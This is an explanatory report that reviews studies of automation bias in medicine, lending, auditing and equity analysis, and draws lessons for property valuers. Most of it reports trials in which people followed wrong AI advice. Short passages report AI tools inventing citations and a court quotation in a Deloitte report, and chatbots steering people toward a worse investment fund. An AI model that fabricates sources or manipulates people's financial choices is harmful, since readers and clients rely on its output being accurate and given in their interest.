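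When the software is right, it can usefully guide a doctor's attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, researchers tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. According to RSNA (2025), the AI improved their accuracy and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Attention given to marked areas leaves less for the rest of the image, which is a problem only if the cancer is in an unmarked area.

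### Estimating a percentage

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people working in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. Fifteen of them had worked in the field for more than 15 years. Of the tasks in these studies, this one is the closest to valuation because participants had to give a number, whereas the radiologists chose a category or decided whether something was there.

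The percentage matters because genetic tests on a tumour need a minimum share of tumour DNA. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample that contains too little and miss a mutation, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely. Judging by eye is difficult partly because cells differ in size, so a few large ones can fill much of the image. Valuers also have to put a single figure on something they cannot measure directly, and competent valuers can reach different figures.

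The software was a working program that detected and classified cells. Rosbach and colleagues trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and then used it partly on images from other collections, so it made the kind of errors a real program might make on unfamiliar material. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and substantially wrong on many of the rest. Participants estimated all 20 unaided, then again two weeks later with the program's percentage on the screen. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

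| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The program reduced the average error, despite the 38 negative consultations. These occurred at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that Kate Goddard and colleagues found in a review of earlier medical studies.

To find out how much the program's figure counted, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a formula to all 560 aided estimates:

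final estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

So participants gave the AI figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. That is not obviously too much, because two equally accurate sources deserve equal weight and these two were fairly close in accuracy. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234.

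More importantly, participants gave the AI figure less weight when it was worse than their own first estimate, but they didn't ignore it. Its weight was 0.30 in those cases, compared with 0.74 when it was better. Under the formula for the second group, a participant who first estimated 30% and then saw a worse figure of 60% would typically finish at about 39%. A valuer who showed the same pattern would discount a poor AVM figure but still move their valuation some way towards it.

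These weights probably overstate the program's influence, because participants made their second estimate from scratch two weeks after the first. Suppose an image is really 50% tumour cells, the AI estimate is 50%, and a pathologist first estimates 30%. Two weeks later, the same pathologist might estimate 40% without seeing the AI estimate, since a large error is partly chance and unlikely to fully recur. The formula would count this as a move halfway towards the AI estimate. The split between better and worse advice has the same weakness, because the AI is most likely to count as better when the first estimate was far from the true value, and a second attempt would tend to improve such estimates anyway.

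Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both estimates unaided, so they could not tell how much the estimates would have moved without the advice. They cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk in which the average weight of advice was 0.54, which suggests that a weight of around a half is not unusual among doctors.

Under time pressure, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on participants' own first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. There were 19 negative consultations with the time limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. However, the errors varied so much that, with 19 cases in each condition, the difference in average error could easily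 be due to chance.

Relying more on the program when rushed may also have been sensible, because participants working alone were less accurate with ten seconds than without a limit. The program reduced their average error by 3.1 points when they were rushed and by 1.8 when they were not, though this difference too could be due to chance. The countdown also differed from the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

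Participants rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 on average with the program and 3.3 without it. They relied on the program more for the estimates they felt more confident about, so low confidence would not have been a sign that they were relying on it. More experienced participants relied on it slightly less.

### Results from real screening

Experiments like these can't show whether software does more good than harm in ordinary work, because the researchers decide how often it will be wrong. There is better evidence from breast screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support.

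According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also cut their reading workload by 44%. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, 1.5% of each group had a false alarm, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers by recalling more healthy women.

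Those results do not rule out that the radiologists overlooked other cancers because the program had not marked them. Some of those cancers would be found before the next screening, for example when a woman noticed a lump. Doctors call these interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted them over the following two years and found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard screening group. The difference could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, but a large increase in missed cancers is very unlikely. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

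The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Sánchez also notes that it tested one AI system in one country. However, studies in Korea and Germany also found higher detection rates with AI. In the Korean study, described in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a single radiologist read each mammogram, an arrangement closer to that of a valuer working alone. The detection rates were 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without. The German study, of 463,094 women, found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. It was not randomised, so its comparison is weaker than the Swedish one.

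### How a misleading tool can still help

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and radiologists working without AI find 74 of the cancers, as in the standard arm of the Swedish trial. Suppose the software marks 85 and misses 15, and that it misleads radiologists on those 15 as badly as it misled the NHS readers.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cancers that the software misses | 11 | 6 |
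| 85 cancers that it marks | 63 | 75 |
| All 100 | 74 | 81 |

The first row applies the NHS readers' 71% and 39%, and the radiologists miss five more cancers. To reach the 81 found in the AI arm of the Swedish trial, they would need to find 12 more of the 85 that the software marks. That would raise their detection rate for marked cancers from 74% to 88%, which seems achievable when the software shows them where to look. The split of 85 and 15 is invented, but it shows that the harm in the eye-tracking study and the benefit in the trial are compatible. The NHS readers' result looks so bad because the researchers chose cancers that the software missed for almost a quarter of the test set.

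Software can add detections only if it flags some cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, suggests that it does. The version used in the Swedish trial gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, which screening had not detected. Only about one mammogram in ten receives that score. The same version gave a lower score to 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found, so they also caught some that the software might have missed.

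Software can miss nearly half of cancers and still find more than an unaided human reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The system identified 54% of the cancers, including ones that doctors diagnosed only later, while the first human reader identified 44%.

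The way the software sorted the mammograms may explain part of the Swedish result. It sent the highest-scoring ones to two radiologists, which concentrated their effort where cancer was most likely. The trial compared the whole arrangement with standard reading, so it cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks. Some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the software had not marked them, and the trial would still have favoured AI if the other gains were larger. A lender could copy the sorting by using an AVM to choose which valuations need a second valuer, without showing anyone the AVM's figure.

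Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when it points them to something specific they can check quickly, and less when it gives them a conclusion. No study has tested this directly, but it would fit the aneurysm results, where specialists looked at the false marks and dismissed them. The idea is less encouraging for valuation, because a radiologist can inspect a marked area in seconds, but a valuer checking an AVM's figure of £460,000 has to find and weigh the comparables, which is most of the work of valuing the house.

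## What happens when a language model gives doctors wrong written advice?

The image-reading programs marked a spot, named a category or gave a percentage. A language model writes its advice in sentences, usually a diagnosis followed by reasons. A doctor can check those reasons against the patient's file, which should make mistakes easier to catch.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written patient cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each case came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which the physicians could consult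 or ignore. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a leading diagnosis and proposed next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received.

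| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

These averages understate the loss on the flawed cases, because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If its physicians did as well as the other group on those three, they scored about 28 points lower on each of the three flawed cases. Scores in the second group also varied more, as one would expect if the physicians did well on some cases and badly on others.

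### Harm, or missing help?

As in the mammogram experiment, all participants received advice, so the 14-point gap may combine harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan that included a group without AI. Physicians with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment.

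If going without advice had lowered the scores of Qazi's physicians by the same 27.5 points, they would have scored about 57% unaided. The misled physicians scored roughly the same on the flawed cases, if the estimate of a 28-point loss is right. On these figures, the wrong advice failed to help but did no harm. The two trials used different physicians and may have used different cases, so the true unaided score could easily be 10 or 15 points higher or lower. The result is therefore compatible with anything from serious harm to none.

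Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial, arguing that any inaccurate information impairs reasoning, so the gap may have nothing to do with automation. Psychologists have good evidence for the first claim. *The Consequences of Reading Inaccurate Information*, a review of experiments, concludes that false statements affect people's later performance even when they should know better, as a by-product of how memory and comprehension normally work. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues also supports the objection, because wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

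Two more groups would answer both questions. One would get no advice, and the other would read the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. Suppose physicians score 57% on the flawed cases when the advice is attributed to ChatGPT, 60% when it is attributed to a colleague and 75% with no advice. Wrong advice from ChatGPT would then lower scores by 18 points, with 15 due to reading bad advice from anyone and only 3 due to the advice coming from a computer.

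If a colleague's wrong advice misleads doctors as much as a language model's, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will probably do little, and they need practice in checking advice from any source. The comparison matters less for total harm than for training. A valuer might ask a colleague about one house in twenty but see a software figure for every house, so the software could cause far more errors even if each wrong figure were no more persuasive than a colleague's.

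### When doctors gain little from good advice

An earlier trial found almost the opposite problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in the model's training data. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only those sources.

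The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points above the unaided physicians. All 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts survived had used the model, so lack of use doesn't explain the small gain.

Some of this apparent under-use may have arisen because the model never gave the physicians the missing points. The researchers developed a careful prompt and pasted in the whole case, whereas the physicians had no training and asked whatever they liked. Eight of the 50 physicians had never used a language model. A physician who types one narrow question about a blood result gets a narrower answer than the researchers did. The scoring also gave marks for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do at length in seconds, but a physician with ten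 minutes per case may leave some out.

In the Pakistani trial that included a group without AI, the physicians achieved about 70% of the available gain (27.5 points out of 39). Neither trial compared trained with untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether training explains this result. The unaided physicians in Pakistan also scored only 43%, compared with 74% in the US trial, which left far more room for the model to help. US physicians do sometimes benefit. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better, as NEJM Clinician reports.

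Warning doctors to be more sceptical might therefore prevent some errors like those in Qazi's trial but worsen the under-use that Goh and colleagues found.

### Learning from outcomes

Doctors in these trials never found out whether they had been right. In practice, feedback might teach them which advice to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, each labelled, supposedly by an AI, as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The labels were the only advice, with no written explanation. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

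The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
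| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still thought the drug worked better for the patients with the "high sensitivity" label. Vinas and colleagues asked only the 105 physicians in the first experiment how reliable the classification had been. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who rated it more reliable did not follow it detectably more.

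The physicians' own treatment choices helped to hide the error. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, which is harder to do from memory, though not impossible. The evidence was plainer in the second experiment. Physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and about 13 of them recovered anyway, but the average physician still thought the drug was moderately effective.

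The task was much simpler than practising medicine. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests, so following it at the start was reasonable. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who saw labels that weren't described as an AI's work, which fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. But the trap doesn't depend on where a label comes from. A valuer who looks for extra comparables only when an AVM reports low confidence will find mistakes only among the low-confidence figures, and may conclude that the others are sound.

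### Does fluent prose hide errors?

NEJM Clinician calls the danger in Qazi's trial a "fluency trap", meaning that a well-written error sounds plausible. The trial could not test this, because both groups read fluent text. A proper test would show some doctors a wrong conclusion in prose and show others the same conclusion as only a label or score. Sánchez found no direct test of this in the research on physicians.

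The clearest evidence comes from lay people. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 of them to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system gave a prediction for each of 12 photographs and was wrong on two. Some participants saw only the prediction and a confidence score, while others also read an explanation written by a language model.

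| Change in accuracy | Prediction and score | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. For example, the AI had wrongly classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole was a little uneven, so a reader who looks back at the photograph can find the asymmetry, which then seems to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

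But the explanations helped on balance. They added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would do net harm only if the AI were wrong on more than about four photographs in ten. This calculation counts every mistake equally, so it understates the harm of serious ones such as a missed cancer.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy in any format. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. The doctors' low starting accuracy is at least as likely an explanation. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had almost no correct answers to lose. A doctor who swapped one wrong diagnosis for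 the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have affected the score.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 31% of the time if the advice was a single answer and 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning. They gave it 80% of the time if it came first in a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification.

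Length alone can't explain this, because the lists and the step-by-step answers were both around 200 words long. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth possibility, whereas a chain of reasoning gives them steps to check. Radiologists were also most accurate overall with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than with no advice. However, the cases GPT-4 got wrong varied with the format. It made mistakes on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with single answers and seven with lists, and some of those mistakes may have been more convincing than others. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

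Fluent reasoning therefore seems to mislead people who cannot check it, but there is no good evidence yet that it misleads professionals more than an answer without reasoning does. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made their own decision first and then saw an AI's recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust and led them to make less use of what only they knew. This could be a problem for surveyors, whose main advantage over the software is that they have been inside the building.

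One trial in ordinary care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support with those of doctors who had none. A classification program could hardly tell the notes apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's advice, and a doctor can accept one wrong sentence without noticeably changing the style of the notes.

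### Older models and rarer errors

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the models in use at the end of 2026. This is less of a problem for Qazi's main result, because the researchers wrote the errors in themselves to see how physicians would respond. The frequency of errors is a bigger problem, because no one would keep using a tool that was wrong half the time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial of warning signals, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but again put errors in three of the six recommendations.

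If the model made fewer errors, doctors would probably catch a smaller share of them. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail checked less and were more likely to follow it when it first failed. Even so, fewer errors would usually get through. If a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the doctor catches five, five errors get through. If a better model is wrong in only one case, at most one error can get through, even if the doctor has stopped checking. A tenfold fall in errors could leave patients worse off only if the doctor had been catching more than nine in ten before, or if the remaining errors were much more serious.

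The remaining errors may also be of a different sort, because a model that seldom misreads a file will go wrong mainly where the file itself is incomplete or mistaken. If a surveyor's site notes leave out a high damp reading, even an excellent model will report a dry wall, and someone who wasn't there won't be able to detect the error by reading carefully.

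## What does the evidence from finance and accounting show?

Lenders often have information that their software lacks, as a surveyor does after taking a damp reading. For example, a supplier may hear that a customer has lost its biggest contract months before any credit score changes. Researchers have tested whether lenders do better when they can act on such information. Others have studied auditors and stock analysts who work with estimates from software. Some of these professionals follow the software too closely, but others give it too little weight.

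### Lenders who can override a credit score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The firms subscribed to a service that scored how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The average firm had more than 7,000 customers, too many to investigate one by one. In November 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the firms an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The other firms still saw a fixed limit.

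Firms with the slider began to depart further from the recommended limits. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults than the other firms. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. Firms without the slider did just as well for public companies and for private ones that used social media. Firms with the slider did worse for customers with many competing suppliers. Their sales orders also grew faster, so they may have accepted that risk deliberately.

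The firms without the slider therefore seem to have relied too much on the model for the customers it knew least about. But this need not be automation bias, because some employers made staff follow the recommended limit strictly or get a senior manager's approval to depart from it. A credit manager could know that a limit was wrong and still apply it. The slider also came with an email, a webinar and a banner encouraging staff to use their private information. That encouragement may have mattered as much as the slider. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations.

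Human judgement can also make lending worse. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a large car-loan company, in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by the human process and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the human process did much worse on risky and complex ones, where one might expect experience to help most. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds, where a loan officer's interests are most likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an officer who earns more by approving more loans has a reason to see a borderline applicant favourably.

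In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a company lending to small businesses. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used soft information (knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers), and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. A valuer who has been inside a house has plenty of soft information, but may also have a client who hopes for a particular figure.

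### Auditors who discount a machine's estimate

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, including figures that its managers had to estimate. In *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), the disputed estimate depended on property values, so the experiment is one of the closest to valuation. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details.

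The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They worked on an invented case about a bank that had set money aside for loans that might go bad. The amount depended on the value of the properties securing those loans. The appraisals were out of date, and the bank's updated values were higher than those of the auditors' own firm. By the audit firm's figures, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

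Some auditors read that the firm's in-house specialists had produced its figures, and others read that its AI system had. The evidence was otherwise identical. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated the property values. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the bank's accounts.

| How the bank updated its property values | Average correction, specialists' figures | Average correction, AI system's figures |
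|---|---|---|
| Uniform method using market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' own judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank had used a uniform method, auditors corrected 71% of the $28 million if specialists had produced the firm's figures, but only 40% if the AI system had. This is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion. Nobody knows the true value of the properties, so the experiment cannot show exactly how large the correction should have been. But the case materials described the specialists and the system as equally reliable, so the same evidence deserved the same weight from either source. The materials also gave auditors a reason to suspect the bank, which had consulted only the two most favourable of three property price indices.

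The finding that the bank's method mattered is less secure. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who could not correctly say who had produced the firm's figures or how the bank had made its estimate. With those auditors included, the AI system's disadvantage no longer depended significantly on the bank's method. Only 4% of participants had used AI on an audit, so some of the aversion may have come from unfamiliarity, and auditors today might respond differently.

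The physicians in Gaube's experiment, by contrast, were misled about equally by wrong advice from an AI system and from a human expert. The results may differ because the auditors could instead accept a figure from a client who did not want any correction. The client was just as reluctant when the evidence came from human specialists, but a machine's figure may be easier to dismiss when there is a convenient alternative. A valuer might similarly dismiss an AVM figure when the client has supplied a list of more favourable comparables.

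How a firm describes its software can also affect reliance. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked auditors to evaluate a client's valuation of a patent against an algorithm's estimate. When the value was highly uncertain, auditors relied more on the algorithm if they had read that it could learn from new data than if they had read that it was fixed. In a second experiment, participants made their own estimates first, and the weight they gave the algorithm's advice followed the same pattern. This preference is reasonable if the algorithm has useful new data to learn from, but an AVM that can learn may have very little in a property market where sales have almost stopped.

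Auditors' feelings about their own skills also affect how they treat AI advice. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments in which highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills just before working on an apparently unrelated audit case. Those who wrote about their weakest skills were more likely to severely discount good AI-supported advice. Both groups received advice of the same quality, so its quality does not explain the extra discounting. An employer who introduces an AVM by telling valuers that their skills are out of date could provoke the same reaction.

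### Analysts with more information than they can weigh

Stock analysts forecast how companies and their shares will perform. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an AI analyst that beat most human ones. It did best when information was plentiful and easy to interpret. Humans did better when a company was in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands.

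The researchers then gave the software the human analysts' forecasts as an additional input. According to a summary in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years. It also substantially reduced extreme errors. Because the software weighed the analysts' forecasts, the study doesn't show whether analysts rely too much or too little on AI when they weigh its advice themselves. It does show that human forecasts contained useful information that the model lacked, and that ignoring either source would reduce accuracy.

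In December 2023 the data company FactSet added a language-model assistant to its platform. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) compared analyst reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the change, using 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered. After the change, the FactSet reports used 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and came out sooner after companies announced their earnings.

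However, their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline occurred mainly among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. Xue and colleagues also trained a simple forecasting program on the information in the reports, along with company data and recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the information was sound and that busy analysts had trouble combining it.

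This resembles the flight experiments, in which people missed failures when they had other work to do. But it isn't clear evidence of over-reliance, because the researchers did not observe anyone accepting a wrong answer from the assistant. They could see who cited FactSet, but not who used the assistant. By contrast, *AI-powered Analysts*, by Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, found that analysts at brokerage firms with more AI forecast earnings more accurately, partly because AI reduced the effects of decision fatigue. Firms that invest in AI may differ in other ways, so neither study settles whether AI helps tired analysts.

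Recent experiments with chatbots give clearer evidence of over-reliance, but mostly among people outside the profession. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), online participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund had significantly less influence than the chatbots, whereas the auditors were more open to advice from a person than from a machine.

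In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 South Korean employees either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for a hypothetical pension. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. This is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.37, except that participants had chosen a portfolio before seeing the advice. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference. Because neither recommendation was wrong, the result measures how much the advice influenced participants, not how often it led them into error.

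### Late and noisy outcomes

Pilots usually discover a serious mistake before the flight is over, but a borrower can take years to default on a mortgage. By then, the lender may have replaced its credit model and the loan officer may have changed jobs. Costello and colleagues could measure results after two months only because suppliers' credit is short-term.

Outcomes also depend on luck as well as judgement. Suppose a loan officer approves 20 loans that the model would have refused. The expected number of defaults is two if the officer's judgement is good (a 10% default rate) and four if the model is right (20%). But even if the model is right, there is about a one in five chance of two or fewer defaults. An officer whose judgement is sound could also have four defaults through bad luck and abandon that judgement.

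Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia and then consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than before, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and made better ones. But everyone was forecasting the same share, and if its price had risen sharply instead, the optimists might have made the better forecasts.

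A lender who follows the model and refuses a sound borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid, whereas a wrongly approved loan eventually defaults. Someone who learns only from visible outcomes will therefore notice when the model is too generous but not when it is too harsh. Auditors may get even less feedback. If a bank's loans go bad two years after an audit, the cause may be property values that were set too high, or it may be a recession. Analysts get more feedback because companies regularly publish their actual earnings, which analysts can compare with their forecasts.

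### Records and incentives

A lender that stores the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and the eventual outcome can pool thousands of cases to find out where overrides help, which no single officer could learn from experience. However, the system in the slider experiment did not save the adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent.

Records of overrides also leave out the cases where an officer wrongly accepted a score. An officer who accepts a score without reading the file leaves the same record as one who checks everything and agrees. Managers who review only the overrides will find the bad ones and may tighten the rules, but they will miss the model's errors that officers accepted. Officers also learn that agreeing with the model attracts no questions, which would encourage over-reliance even in those who doubt the score.

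Other incentives favour overriding the model. A loan officer on commission gains by approving an applicant whom the model would refuse, and an auditor avoids an argument by giving less weight to a figure the client dislikes. The reward comes within days, but evidence that the decision was wrong may take years to appear. People in these jobs can therefore learn which decisions cause them trouble without learning which are accurate. Valuers face a similar incentive when a mortgage depends on their figure matching the agreed price.

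### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules for people receiving welfare payments. According to CFO Dive, the contract was originally worth about A$440,000. The department published the report in July 2025, and in August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns that it cited works that did not exist.

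The department later released letters that show much of what went wrong. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte also had to correct its summary of a Federal Court case, and Fortune (2025) reported that the original contained a fabricated quotation from a judgment. Deloitte acknowledged that staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. It had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use. Deloitte repaid more than A$97,000 but maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations.

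The letters do not describe how anyone checked the references before Deloitte delivered the report. Presumably nobody looked up every source, because a library search would probably have exposed the invented books. But the reviewers may have checked a sample that happened to be sound, or each may have assumed that someone else had checked. Only some of these possibilities involve automation bias. A reviewer who never checks references would also miss a junior colleague's own mistakes.

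Deloitte described the AI's tasks as related to publishing, which may help explain the failure. Staff who think of a task as formatting have little reason to expect new factual errors from it. General wariness of AI might not have helped, because someone can worry about AI errors and still not think to check a footnote that the software was only asked to tidy. Such worry is common in at least one British accounting firm, where ICAS (2026), the Scottish accountants' institute, found in a survey of more than 200 professionals that 72% worried about generative AI producing errors.

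The feedback in this case was unusually quick and clear. It came after about seven weeks, from a reader who knew the field well enough to doubt the references. An outsider can check whether a cited book exists more easily than whether an AI-assisted judgement is too optimistic.

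## Which tasks, people and conditions make over-reliance worse?

In these studies, wrong advice misled some people more than others. Brain-imaging specialists dismissed false marks that worried trainees, yet NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience overlooked cancers they had found when reading alone. People who only monitored a machine caught nearly every failure, while those who also had to steer missed many. Researchers have tried to identify which features of the task, the person and the working conditions explain these differences.

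### What two early reviews found

*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. In four of the healthcare studies, clinicians answered questions before and after consulting a text-based system, and in 6% to 11% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In one of these studies, 7% of answers changed from right to wrong, but the share of correct answers still rose from 29% to 50%.

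Four other healthcare studies included a group without the computer's help. Participants who received wrong advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and those without it made the same error in 172 of 407 (42%), a difference of about 12 errors per 100 cases. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The 12-point difference is far smaller than the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, which had no unaided group.

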